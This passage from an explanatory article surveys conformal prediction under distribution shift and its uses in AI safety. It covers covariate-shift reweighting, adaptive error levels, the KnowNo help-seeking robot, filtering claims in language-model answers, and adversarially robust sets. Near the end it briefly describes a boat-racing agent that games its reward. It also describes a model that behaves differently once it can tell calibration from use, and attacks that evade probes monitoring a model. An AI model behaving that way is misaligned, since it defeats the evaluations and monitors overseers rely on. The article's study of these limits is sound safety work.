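where x is the new case. The new case's own share, with w(x) on top, goes to an infinite score. The threshold is the smallest score at which the accumulated shares reach 1 − α.

Suppose 80 of 100 calibration houses are ordinary and 20 are on the waterfront, but half of the new cases are on the waterfront. Ordinary houses get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and waterfront houses 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The 20 waterfront houses now carry half the total weight, which makes the threshold less stable. A common formula for the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, gives 64, so the 100 houses are equivalent to about 64 equally weighted ones. If the calibration data contain no waterfront houses, there are none to reweight and the guarantee does not apply.

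Tibshirani and colleagues tested split conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with five features. They resampled the test cases to simulate a shift and averaged the results over 5,000 random splits. The ordinary method covered 90.2% of cases without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting by the true density ratio restored coverage to 90.8%.

In practice the user has to estimate the ratio. One way is to train a classifier to tell new cases from calibration cases by their features. If it gives probability p that a case is new, p/(1 − p) is proportional to the ratio. This requires new cases but not their true answers. In the wing test, estimated weights gave 91.0% coverage with either logistic regression or random forests. The test was favourable, however, because it had only five features and the simulated shift had exactly the form that logistic regression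 assumes. Random forests sometimes gave much longer intervals, and their probabilities had to be capped to prevent infinite weights.

### Adjusting the error level over time

When true answers arrive soon after each prediction, the user can correct coverage without knowing what changed. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, update the error level after every outcome:

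αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the prediction set missed and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size, which they set at 0.005. With a 90% target, a miss lowers the working error level by 0.0045 and widens the next set, other things being equal. A hit raises the level by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss. A larger step size speeds up the response to change but makes the widths more erratic.

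Over T predictions, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ)

whatever the data do. The bound holds because once the working error level drops below zero, the method outputs every possible answer and cannot miss. With a starting level of 0.1, the bound is 18.1 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 1.8 after 10,000. Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, gives a tighter limit on excess misses alone, which is 2.1 points after 1,000 predictions with the same settings.

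Gibbs and Candès tried the method on the daily volatility of stock prices. With a fixed error level, coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae fell well below the 90% target during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version stayed close to it. They showed results for four of the 12 stocks they tested, chosen because the fixed method had clearly failed on them. The adaptive version performed well on all 12.

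A method can meet its long-run average coverage even if its misses cluster just after a change. Fang proves that no method can give bounded sets and also control the chance of a miss at every step if the shift is unknown and unrestricted. The method must issue each set before seeing the outcome, and a sudden change can move the outcome far outside the set. Barber and Tibshirani describe average coverage over the stream as the weaker guarantee available when shifts can be large and unknown.

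The observed share of misses can also be low by luck. Fang's method instead controls the average of the true miss probabilities, keeping it below the target at all times with high probability. It adds a safety margin to the count of misses and outputs the whole number line whenever another miss would push the total over the limit. With a 5% target, a 5% chance of failure and one of the margins Fang proposes, it gives no bounded interval for roughly the first 310 steps. Any method with this guarantee must nearly always give unbounded intervals for about the first 20 steps.

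Fang ran 500 simulations of 10,000 steps each, with abrupt changes at steps 4,000 and 7,000. The average miss probability of split conformal prediction rose to about 8%, above the 5% target. Fang's method kept the miss probability below 5% in every run, while Gibbs and Candès's method exceeded 5% at some point in almost every run.

### How much coverage can a shift remove?

Barber and colleagues also derived a limit on the damage that holds for any data. The user gives each calibration example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen in advance, and the loss of coverage is at most

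(w₁d₁ + … + wₖdₖ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₖ)

Here dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the scores changes when the new case swaps places with calibration example i. It is the total variation distance between the distributions before and after the swap, which is the largest difference in the probability of any single event. With exchangeable data every dᵢ is zero, so no coverage is lost, even with unequal weights.

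Setting every weight to 1 gives a bound for ordinary split conformal prediction. In the example where scores stretch from 0–10 to 0–20, each dᵢ is 0.5, because half of the new scores lie above 10, where no calibration score can be. With 99 calibration examples, the loss is at most 49.5 percentage points, so coverage is at least 40.5%, not far below the actual 45%. But calculating this bound requires knowing the distances, which the user can't measure directly when the new cases are unlabelled.

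The bound is more useful as a guide to choosing weights. If conditions drift gradually, recent examples deserve more weight, so the weights might shrink by a factor of 0.99 with each step into the past. With these weights, coverage falls by at most 2 percentage points if the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 per step in total variation. After one abrupt change, the maximum loss is 0.99 raised to the number of examples since the change, or about 37 points after 100 examples and 5 after 300. Lower weights on old data reduce the possible loss but leave fewer useful examples. If all the weights are zero, the bound on the loss is zero, but the interval is the whole number line.

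With these weights, coverage on the electricity data rose from 85.2% to 89.0%, and the intervals became about 7% wider. Also giving recent data more weight when fitting the model raised coverage to 89.3% and made the intervals narrower than the original ones. For the election, Barber and colleagues weighted counties by how similar their populations had been in 2016. Coverage rose from 74.3% to 82.0%, and to 84.0% when the model was weighted too, but this was still well short of 90%.

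Tests of exchangeability can help a user tell from the data whether coverage is likely to fail. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values of successive true answers should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an accumulation of small ones is evidence that the data have changed. Vovk has developed tests that update this evidence as each case arrives, and a 2017 paper he wrote with Gammerman and others used inductive conformal prediction to detect the point of change. These tests need the true answers, and they can detect a change only after some of the changed data have arrived.

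## What can the method do for machine learning safety?

In his 2008 chapter, Papadopoulos recommended attaching a confidence value to each prediction in "risk-sensitive applications" such as medical diagnosis and financial analysis. A system could then use only the predictions above some confidence level and discard the others or pass them to a person. He later published papers on confidence measures for Android malware detection and face recognition.

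All of this concerns the reliability of single predictions. Papadopoulos gives no view on AI risk, alignment or regulation on his university profile or his laboratory's page. He was one of 16 experts who helped write the Cyprus Department of Electronic Communications' *Εθνική Στρατηγική Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης (ΤΝ)* (2020), the country's national AI strategy. The cabinet approved it in January 2020, according to AI Watch's *Cyprus AI Strategy Report*. The strategy proposes a national ethics committee with binding powers, but it is a collective government document and does not show which ideas were his.

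### Acting on some cases and referring the rest

A system can use prediction sets as a simple version of the 2008 filter, acting when the set holds one option and asking a person when it holds several. At 95% confidence, the network in the chapter gave a single label to 84.4% of the Satellite images, so a system with this rule would label those itself and refer the other 15.6% to a person.

The 95% guarantee covers the system and the person together, not the images the system labels itself. If the person always picks the right label when it is in the set, the two fail only when the set misses it. The error rate on images the system labels itself can be higher. The sets missed the true label on 4.67% of all images, and 84.42% of images got a single label, so if every miss fell among those, their error rate would be 4.67/84.42, or 5.5%. If only a fifth of cases got a single label, a 5% miss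 rate overall could mean the system was wrong in a quarter of the cases where it acted alone.

Users of the method also need a rule for handling empty prediction sets. Örnbratt and Hallberg Szabadváry (2025), in *Conformal LLM Multi-label Text Classification with Binary Relevance Approach*, used inductive conformal prediction with language models that label toxic comments, and treated an empty set as a reason to abstain. This is sensible if the comment is unlike anything in the calibration set. On the Shuttle data, however, the empty sets were only a by-product of the threshold, so abstaining on them at 90% confidence would have sent a tenth of the cases to a person for little benefit.

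### A robot that asks for help

The best-known use of this rule in robotics is KnowNo, a planning system from Princeton University and Google DeepMind. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, give the example of a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A language model may confidently choose the metal one. KnowNo works as follows:

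1. The language model receives a description of the scene and the instruction, and proposes four possible next steps. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The program asks the model which option is correct and records the probability it gives to each letter from A to E. This avoids comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, which depend heavily on their length.
3. The nonconformity score is one minus the probability of the correct option. A calibration set of 400 scenarios, each labelled with the correct option, fixes the threshold.
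4. If one option passes the threshold, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person, who chooses from the set or stops the robot if the right option is missing.

Suppose the threshold keeps every option with a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives 48% to the plastic bowl and 41% to the metal one, the robot asks. If it gives 85% to the plastic bowl, the robot goes ahead.

Ren and colleagues guarded against an unlucky calibration set by choosing an error level strict enough to meet the target for 99% of possible sets. With 400 scenarios, a 90% success target requires calibrating at about 93%.

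Tasks with several steps are harder because each action changes what the robot sees next, so the steps are not exchangeable. Calibrating each step separately would not be enough, because five independent steps with 95% coverage each would all succeed only 77% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one calibration example and score it by the step where the model gave the correct option its lowest probability. A new task's lowest probability passes the threshold exactly when every step passes, so the robot can apply the same threshold at each step without knowing what comes later. This makes the threshold looser, so more options pass and the robot asks more questions.

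In simulation and on real robots, KnowNo met the chosen success levels with 10–24% less human help than the baseline methods. Those results date from 2023, and language models have improved a great deal since. With a better model, a robot would need help less often, but the calibration procedure would stay the same.

KnowNo minimises the average number of options in a set only if the model's probabilities are correct. Even then, minimising this average does not necessarily minimise the number of questions. A robot that offers five options in 10% of cases and one in the rest averages 1.4 options, as does a robot that offers two in 40% of cases and one in the rest, but the second robot asks four times as often.

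The proof also assumes that the person always answers correctly. If the robot asks in 40% of cases and the person is wrong in 5% of those, the failure rate can rise by 2 percentage points. People may also rely on a system too much or too little. Bellotti and Zhao (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* that prediction sets can reduce both problems because users can trust the stated confidence. They cite general research on how people work with AI, but no test of people using prediction sets. Prediction sets could also make people rely on a system too much, since a person who trusts a short list may pick the better of two wrong options.

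### Bounding the error of a predicted path

Engineers who verify a safety-critical system traditionally try to prove that every possible behaviour meets a specification written in formal logic. This is rarely feasible when the system contains large neural networks. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, survey a less demanding approach, which guarantees that the system meets its specification with some probability rather than with certainty. Engineers use calibration data to bound the error of a learned component, then design or check the rest of the system assuming the error stays within that bound.

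Suppose a car predicts a pedestrian's position at six moments over the next three seconds. As with the robot, the score has to cover the whole sequence, so an engineer runs the predictor on 99 recorded pedestrians and notes the largest of the six distances between predicted and actual positions for each one. For 95% confidence, the bound is the fifth largest of these 99 scores. If it is 0.8 metres, circles of that radius around the six predicted positions will all contain the pedestrian with a probability of at least 95%. A route that keeps the car outside each circle at the relevant moment is safe at those moments with at least the same probability.

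The same idea works for monitoring a system while it runs. Paoletti (2025), in *Conformal prediction for reliable AI*, describes training a neural network to imitate a slow but exact verification tool. The network predicts whether the system is about to violate a safety requirement. It is fast enough to use in operation but lacks the exact tool's certainty. Conformal prediction bounds its error, and the monitor can reject predictions that are too uncertain.

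How useful this is depends on the acceptable failure rate. A 5% chance of misjudging a pedestrian's path is far too high for a car that meets hundreds of pedestrians a day. By the counting argument, a finite bound at an error level of one in a million requires at least 999,999 calibration examples. Simulation can supply that many, but the guarantee then applies only to simulated conditions. A conformal bound is more plausible as one layer of protection, alongside safeguards such as emergency braking, than as the whole safety case.

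Feedback is also a problem. The recorded pedestrians were reacting to the cars around them, and they will move differently if the new car drives more boldly. Paoletti and colleagues have studied a version of this problem, in which the data come from one behaviour and the predictions are about another. This matters for safety because trying out the new behaviour to collect data may be too dangerous. They reweight the calibration scores, as for covariate shift, but by how much more likely each outcome is under the new behaviour. This does not work if the old data contain no bold driving.

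### Losses other than a miss

Coverage counts every miss equally, so a segmentation that misses one pixel of a tumour is as much an error as one that misses the whole tumour. Anastasios Angelopoulos and others introduced conformal risk control, which bounds the expected value of a loss that the user chooses. Nguyen and colleagues describe it as a step towards decision making, and mention limiting the share of true positives missed in image segmentation as one use.

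The user needs a setting λ that makes the system more cautious as it increases, such as how readily it marks a pixel as tumour. The loss must never rise as λ rises, and it must have a known maximum B. If Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration example i, the method picks the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₖ(λ) + B) / (k + 1) ≤ α

The extra B stands for the new case, whose loss is unknown and might be the worst possible. If the data are exchangeable, the expected loss on the new case is at most α. Suppose the loss is the share of a tumour's pixels that the system misses, so B is 1, and the user accepts an average loss of 10%. With 99 calibration scans, the losses can total at most 9. If the loss is instead 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the rule allows nine misses among the 99 examples and gives the same threshold as ordinary split conformal prediction.

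Very different failures can have the same average loss. A 10% expected loss could mean that the system misses a tenth of every tumour, or that it misses one tumour in ten entirely and finds the rest completely. The user can assign a much larger loss to the worst failures, but this raises the maximum loss B and the amount of data needed. If the maximum loss is a thousand times the acceptable average, the method needs at least 999 calibration cases, even if the loss is zero on all of them.

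The condition that more caution never increases the loss is also restrictive, because marking too much healthy tissue does harm. A 2026 article by Angelopoulos, in the special issue that Nguyen and colleagues introduce, extends the method to losses that can rise and fall as caution increases, and to systems with several settings.

### Removing doubtful claims from an answer

A language model's answers are open-ended, so it is unclear what a prediction set should contain. Conformal factuality avoids this problem by dividing an answer into separate claims, giving each a confidence score, and removing those at or below a threshold.

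To set the threshold, people check the claims in a set of calibration answers. Each answer's score is the highest confidence the system gave to any of its false claims, or zero if every claim was true. With 99 answers and a 90% target, the threshold is the tenth largest score. A new answer keeps a false claim only if its score is above the threshold, and the chance of that is at most 10%.

Filtering can remove true claims as well as false ones. If an answer has five claims with confidence scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40, a threshold of 0.8 leaves only two of them, even if all five are true. Models that state falsehoods confidently push the threshold up, and if it rises above 0.95, nothing is left. An empty answer satisfies the guarantee because it contains no false claims, but it is as useless as an infinite interval. The guarantee also doesn't cover omissions. If an answer recommends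 a drug and then warns of a dangerous interaction, deleting the warning leaves a true statement that could hurt someone.

*Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, a 2026 review of 106 papers by Ashby, Nguyen and Luo, has six categories: factuality, calibration for open-ended tasks, calibration for tasks with fixed options, selective prediction, abstention, and retrieval, where the model looks up documents before it answers. They found no relevant work from before 2023, and the number of publications doubled between 2024 and 2025.

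Ashby and colleagues compared 30 methods and found that those using only a model's text came closer to their target coverage, and gave smaller sets on average, than those using its logits. They had expected the opposite. Logits are the raw numbers from which a model calculates the probability of each next word or word fragment. A method without them may, for instance, ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. The gap was larger for open-ended answers, and Ashby and colleagues suggest that agreement between answers may reflect their meaning more directly than word probabilities do. The finding matters for safety because companies often hide their models' logits. KnowNo needs word probabilities, but an outside tester could calibrate a method based on repeated answers without the developer's help.

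### When someone is trying to break it

Exchangeability is a reasonable approximation when nobody has an interest in violating it, but an attacker does. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to see can make a neural network give a different answer, and calibration on ordinary images does not protect against them.

Paoletti and colleagues developed a version that does, for attacks up to a fixed size. They use verification software to calculate the lowest score each label could have had before the attack. In one of their examples, an image has three possible labels, and an ordinary prediction set keeps those with scores up to 0.75. After the attack the scores are 0.86, 0.91 and 0.28, so the ordinary set keeps only the third label. The lowest possible scores before the attack are 0.23, 0.79 and 0.12, so the robust set keeps the first label as well. With two labels in the set, a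 system following the rule described earlier would ask for help instead of acting.

Paoletti wants to apply this to probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and flag signs of unsafe behaviour. Conformal prediction would bound how often a probe is wrong, even when an attacker manipulates that activity. The project was at an early stage in November 2025. The guarantee would depend on an assumed limit on the size of the attack, which is hard to choose for language because an attacker can reword a prompt completely without changing the request.

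### Foundation or narrow tool?

Bellotti and Zhao make the broadest case for the method. They sort the risks of AI into seven categories and find a use for conformal prediction in four. It gives reliable error rates, and tests based on its p-values can warn that the data have changed. Calibrating by group can reduce differences in performance between populations, and regulators can check the resulting error rates, which Bellotti and Zhao connect to the European Union's AI Act. Their account is sympathetic, since Bellotti wrote his doctoral thesis on conformal prediction and the essay appeared in a book for Alexander Gammerman's 80th birthday.

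The method does not guarantee a large prediction set for an unusual case. Bellotti and Zhao expect one, which would warn the system to be careful, and they mention 11 crashes between 2018 and 2021 in which Tesla cars on autopilot hit stationary emergency vehicles. But intervals based on absolute error do not widen for unusual cases, and a network that is confidently wrong about a strange image will give a small set. The warning works only if the score measures how unusual the input itself is, as in a method Bellotti and Zhao cite for spotting abnormal ship movements.

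Their own experiments also show that coverage can be far below the average for a particular group. They trained a network to predict Americans' income bands. Ordinary split conformal prediction met its overall targets of 80% and 90%, but coverage was extremely low for Black women and Asian men aged 31 to 55 who earned at least $140,000. They defined these groups partly by high income, so some of the shortfall may come from the rarity of such incomes and not from race or sex. Calibrating by group brought coverage close to the target but made the prediction sets larger.

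The narrower view of the method rests largely on points that its own researchers accept. Paoletti says that the data change between calibration and use "more frequent than not". Bellotti and Zhao list no conformal remedy for privacy and security, biased predictions, or what they call objective misalignment, where a system pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Their example is an AI trained to play a boat-racing game, which was rewarded for points and so drove in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race. Conformal prediction could have given an accurate interval for the boat's final score despite this misalignment.

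Ashby and colleagues are more optimistic about language models. They write that the method can make accepted outputs "more likely to be correct, factual, and aligned with human values". This is possible if people can label calibration outputs as acceptable or unacceptable, because the method can then limit how often an unacceptable output gets through. It does not correct for problems the labellers overlook. It also assumes that the model behaves in use as it did during calibration. A model that could tell the two apart and had reason to act differently would violate that assumption. For a system with an unacceptable goal, this is the most important case, and more calibration data of the same kind would not reveal it.
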